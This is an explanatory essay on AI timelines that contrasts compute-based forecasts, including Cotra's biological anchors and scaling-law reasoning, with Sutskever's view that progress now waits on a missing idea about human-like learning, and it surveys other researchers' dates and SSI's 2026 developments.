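# AI timelines if progress depends on new ideas rather than more compute

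## What it means for progress to wait on ideas or on compute

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone, such as doing a programmer's whole job. The most useful timelines are probability distributions, since nobody knows the date. Many timelines rely on compute, the amount of calculation developers use to train and run AI systems and to test research ideas. Compute is measurable and has grown steadily for more than a decade, so a forecaster who knows how much a milestone needs can extend the trend to estimate a date.

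That only works if reaching the milestone depends on compute. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence, argued otherwise in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He put an AI that learns as well as a person "5 to 20" years away and said that nobody yet knows how to build it. If he is right, the forecaster has to estimate when someone will have an idea that nobody has had yet, which is very different from estimating the size of next year's data centres.

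### Training, scaling laws and effective compute

A modern AI system is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers. Training means giving the network a batch of examples, measuring its error (called the loss), adjusting the numbers slightly to reduce that error, and repeating the process with the next batch. A language model begins with pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. Developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and a score for each attempt guides further adjustments.

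As compute and data grow, loss falls in a regular, measured pattern called a scaling law. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, describes this pattern as a power law, in which every doubling of an input brings the same fractional improvement. If each doubling of compute cut the loss by 5% (an invented number), ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold increase, would leave the loss at 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60% of where it started. Each further improvement costs more than the last, but a company can estimate how much a bigger training run will lower the loss before paying for it. Sutskever calls this "a very low-risk way of investing your resources".

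Sarma and colleagues warn, though, that the link between loss and general intelligence is unclear, so even if a scaling law held perfectly, it could remain uncertain whether a model with low enough loss would be a good scientist. Scaling laws can also fail. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) find them highly predictive over a limited range but cite cases where the simple versions break down.

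Algorithmic progress is any improvement in method that gives the same result for less compute. The standard example is AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed to match its performance has since fallen about threefold a year. Effective compute accounts for improvements in both hardware and methods by multiplying physical compute by the gain in efficiency. A laboratory with four times the chips and a method that needs half the compute has eight times the effective compute.

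Genewein and colleagues estimate the yearly growth in effective compute across the field by multiplying three factors: 1.5 for calculation per dollar, 2.5 for hardware spending and 3 for better algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten. At that rate, effective compute would be about 1,000 times larger by the end of the decade. They stress that each factor is uncertain, and they cite one estimate that puts the factor for algorithms at 6.

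They add that most of those algorithmic gains came from many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs. So even "compute-driven" progress depends on a steady supply of ideas, and the missing idea in this dispute has to be bigger than the usual tweak. Effective compute converts a better method into compute by estimating how much calculation the old method would have needed to do equally well. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, pointed out in a 2026 update that this requires an agreed measure of "equally well", and that treating training compute as one number that determines capability looks "increasingly fraught". The conversion is also undefined if the old method could never have done equally well with any amount of compute.

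### The thousandfold test

A milestone is compute-bound if people could reach it with known methods and enough hardware, and insight-bound if it requires an idea that nobody has had yet. The test is whether people using today's methods would reach the milestone with 1,000 times more compute.

Sutskever doesn't use these two terms himself, but speaks of an "age of scaling", from about 2020 to 2025, giving way to an "age of research". He comes closest to the test when he says he doubts 100 times the scale would transform everything. Sarma and colleagues call the same question the capability crux and consider it arguably the central disagreement in forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do nearly everything people can.

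The size of the multiplier matters. An earlier version of the test, Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, considered what could be built with the ideas of 2020 and a trillion times more compute. With that much compute, brute-force approaches such as simulating evolution start to count as known methods, and two people who would disagree sharply about a factor of 1,000 might well agree. A factor of 1,000 is more useful for the test because compute would grow by roughly that much over the next few years if the trend holds.

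Here is what the distinction does to a forecast, with invented numbers. Suppose a milestone needs 1,000 times today's effective compute. If effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year, the wait in years is

log(1,000) ÷ log(*g*).

If compute grows tenfold a year, a milestone that needs 1,000 times today's compute is three years away. If spending on hardware stops rising and only the other two factors continue, growth drops to 4.5 times a year and the wait becomes 4.6 years. If algorithms improve sixfold a year instead of threefold, growth rises to 22.5 times a year and the wait falls to 2.2 years. A fivefold error in the growth rate therefore changes the date by less than two and a half years. The effect of an error in the requirement is just as easy to calculate. At tenfold growth, a milestone that needs 100,000 times today's compute arrives two years later than one that needs 1,000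 times.

If an idea is missing, the same growth in compute can't be used to predict a date. Laboratories would have 1,000 times the compute after three years and a million times after six, but the milestone would still be out of reach. No amount of compute is enough without the idea, so there is no correct number to put in the formula. A forecaster can still say something about how long such ideas tend to take, but must base it on something other than the growth curve.

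### Cases in between

Many new ideas would only reduce the compute needed to reach a milestone. Sutskever's example is value functions, which estimate partway through an attempt whether it is going well, so a model can learn before it gets a final score. He expects them to make reinforcement learning more efficient, but says that anything they make possible can be done without them, only more slowly. Suppose a milestone needs a million times today's compute with known methods, and a new idea would cut that to a thousand times. If compute grows tenfold a year, the milestone arrives in three years if the idea is found soon and in six if it never is. This milestone counts as insight-bound under the thousandfold test, even though compute growth alone would be enough to reach it if it continued at that rate.

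Finding an idea may also take large experiments. Sutskever thinks the great ideas needed little compute. AlexNet used two graphics processors, and no experiment in the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used more than 64. Patel replied that the transformer became the standard over time, because people validated it at higher and higher levels of compute, and that a laboratory with 50 candidate ideas needs some way to tell which is the next transformer. Sutskever accepted this history but thinks proving an idea takes some compute, not the largest amount anyone has. If Patel is right, more compute shortens the search, but we still can't predict from the amount of compute when the search will end.

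Some ideas are useless until compute is cheap. Sutskever recalls that in the 1990s people had pretty good ideas, but their computers were too small to show it, so their demonstrations convinced no one. A sceptic at the time would have taken the weak results as evidence against the ideas. Such cases complicate the test, because a milestone can look insight-bound when the necessary idea has already been published, and nobody can be sure until someone has the compute to check.

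### How to read a forecast

In December 2025 Eli Lifland, a co-author of the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate coding at a leading AI company by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085. Mid-2032 is his median, meaning he thought the milestone was equally likely to come before or after that date. His 10–90 range, from mid-2027 to 2085, extends five years before the median and more than fifty years after it, which the median alone doesn't show. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median roughly a year and a half earlier. Sutskever attached no probabilities to "5 to 20", so it could be a 10–90 range or a much narrower one.

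For an event with no trend behind it, the natural quantity is a hazard rate, the chance per year that the event happens given that it hasn't happened yet. If the hazard rate is 5%, an idea that hasn't arrived by the start of a year has a one in twenty chance of arriving during that year. Kokotajlo, another author of the model, wondered in the same post whether to treat new paradigms this way, as a percentage chance per year of changing the slope of progress.

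### What exactly people are dating

Forecasters give dates for quite different milestones. Three of those below come from the AI Futures Project, and the last comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers.

| Milestone | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Human-like learner | The system learns new skills as well as a person does, and becomes superhuman by learning |
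| Automated Coder (AC) | A leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | The AI can fully automate AI research, doing as well as if every human researcher at the company were as skilled as its best one |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | The AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
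| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |

AC and SAR differ mainly in what the AI Futures Project calls research taste, the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. TED-AI is much broader. In the group's model, it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. The human-like learner, unlike the others, is defined by how it acquires skills rather than which skills it has. Sutskever compares it to a brilliant, eager 15-year-old who knows very little but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor.

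Forecasters also use two measurements to judge how near such milestones are. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a kind of work, so with an uplift of 2 in coding, the same work takes half the time.

Sources define "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) differently. In Grace and colleagues' survey, it covers every task, including physical work. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that asked about "human-level machine intelligence", which requires only doing more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* uses the same initials for cognitive tasks only and reports a median of 2030, compared with 2047 in Grace and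 colleagues' survey. Some of that 17-year gap must come from the different definitions, and some from asking different people at different times.

The same forecasters can give dates that far apart for different milestones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel survey from April and May 2026. The median expert expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, while the experts' median for AGI was 2050. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the non-physical work of every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The 2050 figure assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert considered 80% likely.

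People often leave out conditions like that one when they quote a date. The AI Futures Project's forecasts, for example, now assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible and that no government slows it down. A capability can also exist for years before it changes much, so a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be correct, as Sarma and colleagues observe.

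Wording alone can also change forecasts a lot. Grace and colleagues got an answer 17 years away when they asked for the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance, but 34 years away when they named the years and asked for the probabilities. They also asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *occupation*, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2116 for occupations and 2047 for tasks. The two questions are nearly equivalent, and Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers differ so much.

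The thousandfold test has to be applied to each milestone separately, because some milestones may be compute-bound and others insight-bound. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that current methods might well lack human-level learning on the job, but he was not sure that automating AI research required it. Someone could consistently expect more compute to produce an Automated Coder in 2028, expect a human-like learner only in 2040, after a new idea, and accept Sutskever's range.

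## The case that an idea is missing, and the dates its holders give

In an interview released on 25 November 2025, Patel asked Sutskever for his forecast for a system that could learn as well as a human and as a result become superhuman. Sutskever answered, "I think like 5 to 20," and confirmed that he meant years, in an exchange that took about fifteen seconds. Counted from the release date, the range runs from November 2030 to November 2045.

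He gave no probabilities or median and didn't explain where either number came from. Patel's question also combined two milestones, matching people at learning and surpassing them at any job. Sutskever expects his learner to go through a period of trial and error after release, so it would reach the first milestone some time before the second. He didn't make clear which one his numbers refer to. If that period lasted three years, the "5" could mean a human-like learner in late 2027 that becomes superhuman in late 2030, or one that first appears in late 2030.

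### Why Sutskever thinks something is missing

In Patel's earlier interview, *Ilya Sutskever* (2023), Sutskever thought it unlikely that language models would have created little economic value by 2030. If they did disappoint, he guessed the reason would be that they were unreliable and people still had to check every answer. By late 2025 he had the more basic complaint that models generalise far worse than people do, meaning that what they learn from one set of examples carries over poorly to different cases.

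He was trying to explain why models scored very well on hard tests while their effect on the economy lagged far behind, and why a model that was fixing one bug could introduce a second and then, when the user pointed this out, bring back the first. He suspects that companies want good scores at launch and so design reinforcement-learning exercises that resemble the tests. He compared today's models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. In his view, a classmate who practises for 100 hours and also does well will probably have the better career. He considers the models' training even more extreme than the first student's, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate more.

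Sutskever complains that models fail at things a competent person finds easy, and that they need far more training than a person to become good at anything. The complaint about failures is weaker now, because coding agents have improved a great deal since 2025 and developers can often fix a particular weakness by training on it. But his argument depends on the complaint about learning, which still stands if the improvement comes from more training, since the first student would also improve with another 10,000 hours. He points out that a 15-year-old has taken in a tiny fraction of the data that a model trains on, yet understands what they do know more deeply.

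Sutskever infers that people have a better general method of learning than current AI, and that since people have it, it must be possible to build. His evidence is that people learn mathematics and programming well, although both are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He accepts that evolution may explain why people learn quickly when a task depends on sight, hearing or movement. In an example he credits to Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, a teenager learns to drive in about ten hours. Sutskever recalls that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive, so a new driver may have much of the hard part in place before the first lesson.

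The inference has a gap, because people may learn a new skill using much older abilities. A child doing algebra may be drawing on an inherited capacity for language or for reasoning about space, and the people who invented algebraic notation chose forms that human minds could manage. One of Sutskever's own examples also suggests that inherited abilities matter. He describes a man who lost his emotions through brain damage, stayed articulate and could still solve puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever suggests that emotions act as part of a person's value function and that evolution hard-coded them. He also thinks the value function lets a learner driver improve without a teacher. If so, part of what makes people good learners is inherited. That part may be small and simple, as he believes, but the missing piece might then include a few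 built-in preferences as well as a principle of learning.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Second Interview With Ilya Sutskever* (2025), agrees with Sutskever that people have a very strong general ability to learn and that models lack whatever the talented student has. But he thinks the gap is smaller. He argues that people take in much richer data than text, so the usual comparison makes models look worse than they are. He also thinks people are less robust than Sutskever supposes and don't generalise all that well.

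Some experimental evidence suggests that current methods can narrow the gap. Abram Demski, who debates timelines with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), cites the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train language models on about as much language as a person learns from. Transformers reached the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 whose writing Demski compares to a middle-school pupil's, after some changes to the architecture and repeated passes over the same text. This is a large gain in efficiency from ordinary engineering, but the models still fall well short of a 15-year-old who has heard and read a similar amount.

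Sutskever's case also requires that scale won't make up for poor generalisation. His support for this is more a judgement than an argument. He doubts that 100 times the scale would transform everything, and he notes that pre-training data is finite and that reinforcement learning uses a lot of compute for little learning per attempt. The field would reach a hundredfold increase in about three and a half years at the growth in physical compute that Genewein and colleagues estimate, so this part of his case should be tested before the near end of his range.

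If more compute and data won't close the gap, closing it will take better methods. Sutskever thinks companies have neglected the search for them because scaling was so dependable that everyone did it, leaving "more companies than ideas". Mowshowitz doubts that the research ever stopped. He accepts that enlarging pre-training would no longer be worth the cost if companies changed nothing else, but he expects them to keep changing other things.

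Sutskever said that human neurons may do more computation than researchers think, which could make the problem harder. In that case, the milestone would have to wait for more compute as well as a new idea. He also said that timelines might be long, and gave this as one reason his company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), might drop its plan to go straight to superintelligence without selling products on the way.

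Patel used the phrase "stalls out" to describe what would happen to current methods, and asked whether that meant AI companies would earn no more than the low hundreds of billions of dollars. Sutskever replied that even stalled companies could make "stupendous revenue", though maybe not profits. Three days later he clarified on X that scaling would keep bringing improvements and wouldn't stall, but that something important would still be missing, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025). The Decoder describes this as walking back his comments, but the change was small, since he had told Patel both that current methods would "peter out" and that they would continue to improve without becoming the real thing.

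The clarified view is more plausible than the original but harder to test. A system built with current methods would count against it if the system could become good at an unfamiliar profession from about as much experience as a person needs. Rising benchmark scores and revenues don't count against it.

### From the reasons to the range

If all of this is right, known methods won't produce a human-like learner even with a hundred times the compute. That doesn't establish whether the learner is 5 years away or 20. Someone could accept all of Sutskever's reasons and expect the idea next spring, or in 2090. The existence of people shows that such a learner is possible but not how soon one will be built, just as birds showed that flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane.

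To derive a date, he would have needed to estimate how long it will take to find the idea, to prove it and scale it up, and then for the learner to surpass people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that scaling up takes three years and learning on the job takes one. The near end of his range would then leave one year for finding the idea, which makes sense only if somebody nearly has it already, and the far end would leave sixteen. The whole width of the range would then come from the search, and he said almost nothing about how long that should take.

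Sutskever may believe that somebody already has the missing idea. He told Patel that he has opinions about what the missing principle is, and that SSI had made "quite good progress" over the past year. Perhaps he expects 5 years if his own research works, and 20 if it fails and other people have to start from somewhere else. That is a guess, and he gave no sign of whether it's correct.

Critics complain that Sutskever offered no evidence for his forecast of 5 to 20 years. Patel asked him twice how people might build a machine that learns as humans do. The first time, Sutskever talked about value functions, which help explain how a learner can tell that it's doing well but not why it generalises. The second time, he declined to answer, saying that researchers no longer discuss all their ideas freely. The critics ask why he didn't say 5 to 20 months, or 50 to 200 years, and argue that if the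 forecast was a gut feeling, everyone should disregard it.

They also doubt that being a gifted researcher makes someone a good forecaster. Geoffrey Hinton, who created AlexNet with Sutskever and Alex Krizhevsky, predicted in 2016 that deep learning would outperform radiologists within about five years, and said that people should stop training radiologists. Hospitals were still hiring them long after 2021. In 2023 Hinton said that AI might surpass people in 5 to 20 years, and he repeated that range in 2024 and 2025. Read literally, his window moved from 2028–2043 to 2030–2045, the same as Sutskever's. More likely, both men were using the range loosely, to mean neither imminent nor remote.

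Sutskever's hunch seems to deserve some weight, because he worked on several of the advances behind today's models and has seen research that outsiders haven't. His secrecy shouldn't add to that weight, because a company would have reason to keep quiet whether or not it had a great idea. He also has a stake in the answer. Investors valued SSI at $32 billion before it had a product, and few would have done so if he had told them to expect one in 50 years. Other researchers can dispute his arguments that something is missing, but not his "5 to 20" years, because he gave no argument for that range.

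### Others who think an idea is missing

Well-known researchers who think current methods lack something important give quite different dates, and some decline to give one. This suggests that the premise alone doesn't lead to a particular date.

Benson-Tilsen holds the most demanding version of the premise. In the dialogue with Demski, he argues that a strong mind needs a whole collection of algorithmic ideas, which evolution found through an enormous search with a rich signal about which designs worked. He thinks people have found few of these ideas, and he doesn't think much of those few. He also distinguishes copying an idea from arriving at it oneself. Children largely work out for themselves what a chair is and then learn the word for it, but he thinks language models don't form concepts this way. He concludes that AGI isn't extremely likely within ten years. He is arguing against other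 people's confidence and doesn't give a date of his own in the dialogue.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said that one or two more breakthroughs may be needed to reach AGI. He often says current systems lack continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training ends. In 2025 he estimated that AGI was five to ten years away. His 2026 estimate is five to eight years, according to Frontier Voices, a site that summarises AI leaders' public statements. His window has therefore barely moved, from 2030–2035 to 2031–2034.

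Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in an October 2025 podcast interview that AGI was about a decade away. He too listed continual learning among the deficits, but he seemed to think progress depended less on one great discovery than on working through a long series of difficult but solvable problems. LeCun wants systems that learn how the physical world works and can plan within it. He said in October 2024 that getting all the parts to work would take years, if not a decade, and he has since left Meta to build such systems at his own company. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in September 2025 that language models imitate people and don't learn from the consequences of their own actions.

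| Who | What is missing | Date given | When he said it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever | Learning that generalises as well as a person's | 5 to 20 years (2030–2045) | November 2025 |
| Hassabis | Perhaps one or two breakthroughs, with continual learning a likely candidate | 5 to 8 years (2031–2034) | 2026 |
| Karpathy | Continual learning and several other abilities | About a decade (around 2035) | October 2025 |
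| LeCun | Models of the physical world, with memory and planning | Years, if not a decade (up to about 2034) | October 2024 |
| Sutton | Learning from experience in pursuit of goals | None in that interview | September 2025 |
| Benson-Tilsen | A whole collection of algorithmic ideas | None, but AGI by 2035 not extremely likely | 2025 |

Some of these dates differ because they are for different milestones. Sutskever gave a date for a learner, while most of the others gave dates for AGI. But even people who agree on the diagnosis can disagree widely about timing. Demski grants Benson-Tilsen that the models of 2025 did poorly at novel tasks, needed far more data than people and couldn't do what a person with the same knowledge could. Yet by Benson-Tilsen's account, Demski gives about a 50% chance of fast, self-improving general intelligence by 2029.

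Demski's main reason is that laboratories have already changed their methods when the old ones were reaching their limits. Pre-training alone can at best match what people write. In November 2022, ChatGPT added training on people's judgements of its answers, which raises the limit to what people can recognise as good. In September 2024, reasoning models added training on problems whose answers a computer can check, so models can learn from solutions no person wrote. Demski counts these as two big changes in four years and asks what the next four might bring.

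Demski had also argued that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped right around the human level. Benson-Tilsen replied that it wouldn't be odd, because the training data comes from humans, and Demski conceded the point as far as pre-training goes. Mateusz, another participant in their discussions, suggested that Demski was playing whack-a-mole: he could imagine a fix for each weakness that Benson-Tilsen named, but he ought to expect further weaknesses that nobody had named yet. Demski accepts that there may be many more, but he answers that researchers who are trying to make AI more capable lose some time when an attempt fails and can then try again. That makes eventual success likely, but the date depends on how many attempts they will need, which remains unknown.

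Some of the evidence in the dialogue is now out of date. Demski reported that models made basic logical errors when he asked them to prove a new theorem, and that with newer versions the errors only became harder to spot. AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Those proofs remove one of the clearest examples of something novel that models couldn't do, though they don't show that the systems learn efficiently. Benson-Tilsen's case now depends more on how much data models need and on whether they form concepts of their own.

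More generally, Mowshowitz finds it strange that people who say AI still needs some new idea imply that new ideas have probably stopped coming. He counts a steady supply of innovations as part of carrying on as before, including many that each have a low chance of working. His argument is stronger if any one of them would be enough, since ten independent ideas with a 10% chance each give about a 65% chance that at least one works. But if a strong mind needs several different things, Benson-Tilsen has the better case. If it needs five, and researchers have a 65% chance of finding each within some period, they have about a 12% chance of finding them all. These numbers are invented, but they show why two people can agree that ideas are missing and still disagree by decades.

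Averaging the dates in the table would be a mistake, because they aren't independent estimates. Demski admits that his views depend heavily on whom he has talked to most recently. His median for superintelligence is decades away after conversations with Benson-Tilsen, but a single-digit number of years away after conversations with Kokotajlo. The researchers in the table also follow one another's arguments, and several of them settle on roughly a decade, as did Patel, who at the time thought full AGI was 10 to 20 years away. The list also probably leaves out many of the people with the longest timelines. Sutskever, Hassabis and LeCun all run organisations that are trying to find the missing pieces, and someone who expected the search to take a century would be less likely to start or lead one.

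People who believe an idea is missing also don't have to expect a late date. Sutskever's whole range falls before 2050, the experts' median for AGI in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. The two forecasts are for different milestones, so the gap between them means little, but by other experts' standards his "age of research" clearly isn't a forecast of slow progress.

### Safe Superintelligence in 2026

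Sutskever doesn't appear to have restated or revised his range in 2026. Any progress he is making toward the missing idea should show up at SSI, but the company has said very little.

On 27 July 2026 Nvidia announced that it had invested in SSI and would give it access to its new Vera Rubin systems, enough to increase SSI's compute by an order of magnitude. Nvidia didn't disclose the sum, but Bloomberg put it at $5 billion, according to the business news site Verdict. Sutskever said in the announcement that SSI had "research that is worthy of scaling up". Neither company gave a date for a product or for superintelligence, and they still described SSI as a "straight-shot" laboratory. That description is weak evidence that Sutskever hasn't lengthened his forecast, since he had named long timelines as a reason to give up the straight shot.

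The deal fits what he told Patel in November 2025, when SSI had raised $3 billion. He said SSI had enough compute to prove its ideas, partly because rivals spend so much of theirs on serving customers, and that the largest amounts help mainly when a company wants to build the best possible system. If SSI now wants ten times as much compute, it may have proved something to its own satisfaction, but a company whose small experiments had been inconclusive would also want more. Nvidia says it invested after getting rare access to the research, and SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) adds that Nvidia credited SSI with several significant research milestones. But Nvidia makes the chips that SSI will use, so its praise is weaker evidence than an independent researcher's would be.

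Sutskever has said a little about the research, which concerns "overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions", according to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab* (2026). This matches what he told Patel about his research taste, that he looks for simple ideas that take the right inspiration from the brain, as the artificial neuron did. These descriptions are too vague to show how far the work has got. Patel also asked why Daniel Gross, SSI's co-founder and first chief executive, had left for Meta if the company was making breakthroughs. Sutskever answered that Meta had offered to buy SSI, that he had refused, and that Gross was the only person to go.

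In late August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides has invested in SSI, expected the company to launch its first language model within days. Unnamed experts told the newspaper that the model could update its weights, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, while reading a document. Existing models hold new information in a temporary window of text and lose it when the conversation ends. A working model that kept what it learned would have been important evidence, because it would have at least part of what Sutskever wants. But the report relied on an investor's remark, a post on X about a model from an unidentified company, and speculation, and SSI did not launch a model by the end of August.

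The forecasting company FutureSearch points out in *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) that by October SSI had gone 28 months without releasing a model, product or paper. FutureSearch had cut its estimate of the chance that SSI would release or announce anything in 2026 from 38% in August to 8%. It gives a 42% chance that SSI will still have shown the public nothing by the end of 2028. It puts the chance of a research publication or demonstration coming first at 30%, a hosted model or developer interface at 21%, and a consumer or business product at 7%.

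FutureSearch wrongly dates Sutskever's interview with Patel to July 2026, and so treats his openness to a gradual release as a recent softening. He had expressed that openness eight months earlier, and SSI had stayed silent since, so there is less reason to expect a release soon. FutureSearch also expects SSI to have a model in the same class as the leading laboratories' by around April 2031, without showing it to the public. That date falls just inside Sutskever's range, but a model could match the leading laboratories' models and still learn much less efficiently than a person.

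## Timelines anchored to compute

Outsiders can count AI chips, even though they can't tell how close SSI is to its idea. Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, which the research organisation Epoch AI updated in November 2026. The total increase is about 10,000-fold.

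Compute is also easier to forecast than most things in AI, because companies have to plan for it. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so much of the compute of 2028 is already visible in construction sites and loan agreements. In February 2026 Epoch AI projected that the investment it tracks would total $155.1 billion in the first quarter. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported an actual figure of $156.1 billion. Sarma and colleagues see some predictive value in the investment itself, since the investors are well informed and have money at stake.

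More compute has also brought more capability, partly because some ideas that had looked weak on the small computers of the 1990s worked on larger ones. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky is unimpressed by the record of critics who say that current systems lack real understanding, because these critics haven't defined understanding well enough to predict which tasks will be hard for AI. On this view, what Sutskever attributes to a missing idea may be one more weakness that larger systems and ordinary research will remove.

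### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, produced the best-known compute-based forecast in 2020. She asked when a developer could first afford to train a "transformative" model, meaning one whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. To answer, she estimated how much compute the training would take with 2020 methods and how quickly that amount would become affordable.

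Nobody knew how much compute transformative AI would take, so Cotra used the human brain as a guide. *Biological Anchors* (Scott Alexander, 2022) explains her calculation. The brain does the equivalent of perhaps 10^15 FLOP per second, though the estimate she relied on ranged from 10^13 to 10^17. She assumed that an AI would need ten times as much, because engineers' designs are often less efficient than evolved ones. A neural network of that size would have about 10^15 adjustable numbers, or 10,000 times as many as GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model at the time. Scaling laws then give a rough estimate of how much training such a network needs.

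That estimate depends heavily on the effective horizon, which is roughly how long a model must work before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. Feedback is immediate when a model predicts a word but can take years when it runs a company. Training with a horizon a thousand times longer takes about a thousand times more compute. Cotra considered three ranges for the horizon and added three quite different comparisons with biology. The medians below come from a 2022 summary by Epoch AI, on which Cotra gave detailed feedback.

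| Anchor | What the training compute corresponds to | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's calculation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback within about 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15–20% |
| Genome | A network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
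| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 15–20% |
| Evolution | All the calculation in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

Cotra assigned the last 10% of her probability to the possibility that every anchor was much too low. Summaries of her report differ on whether she gave the short horizon 20% and the long one 15%, or the reverse. She calculated the evolution figure by multiplying about 10^16 seconds by 10^20 animals and by 10^5 FLOP per second per animal, treating each as a nematode worm. The anchors span a factor of ten trillion, so the forecast depends heavily on their weights.

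She then projected three trends to estimate when each amount would become affordable. The price of compute would halve every 2.5 years. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion by 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the largest economy's output. Every two to three years, better algorithms would halve the compute required.

Under the medium-horizon anchor, for example, the training run would have cost 3 × 10^17 dollars in 2020, when a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP. That is thousands of times the world's yearly output. By 2045 the price of computation would have halved ten times, and so would the amount needed if algorithms improved at the middle of her range. Together these changes would cut the cost about a millionfold, to roughly $300 billion. If the American economy grew 3% a year, that would be a little under 1% of its output, so somebody could afford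 the run in about 2045.

The anchors that require more compute pull the overall forecast later. Cotra's model gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Its median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* reports that she also gave a conservative version with a median of 2090 and an aggressive one with a median of 2040. Cotra warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that the numbers were "very much in flux".

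### Where new ideas enter

In Cotra's model, a new idea has the same effect as a cheaper chip. Over the 25 years of the example, better algorithms cut the compute needed about a thousandfold, and falling prices cut the cost of compute by the same factor. So even this forecast relied on many ideas that nobody had thought of by 2020. With 2020 methods, the medium-horizon anchor would have required about 300 billion times the compute used for GPT-3, so it would have failed the thousandfold test by a wide margin.

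Unlike Sutskever, Cotra treated new ideas as predictable in aggregate. She distinguished steady improvement from "breakthrough" progress, which makes an impossible training run feasible, but her efficiency trend covers only steady improvement. She based that trend mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress towards a transformative model, because researchers can tune their methods directly on an image-recognition test but not on a model that nobody has built.

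Cotra thought her model probably overstated the chance of transformative AI in the near term, because of unforeseen bottlenecks, and understated it in the long term, because researchers would find approaches that didn't depend on scaling up the methods of 2020. In her view, unexpected ideas would mostly bring the date forward.

### What the forecast got wrong

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalled that she had previously put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at about 15%, with a median of about 2050. She moved the median to 2040 and attributed most of the change to further thought and conversation rather than to events.

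Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compared Cotra's assumptions with measured growth, using figures John Crox assembled in 2025. Her estimates of spending and the price of computation were close, so she more or less predicted the boom in data centres. But algorithms improved about threefold a year, while she had assumed roughly 1.3-fold. Because of this and a few smaller underestimates, she expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold.

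Alexander traces the main error to AlexNet. By the late 2010s, matching its performance was an easy task on which researchers had already made most of the available gains, while the leading language models had far more room to improve. Later research found that measured algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

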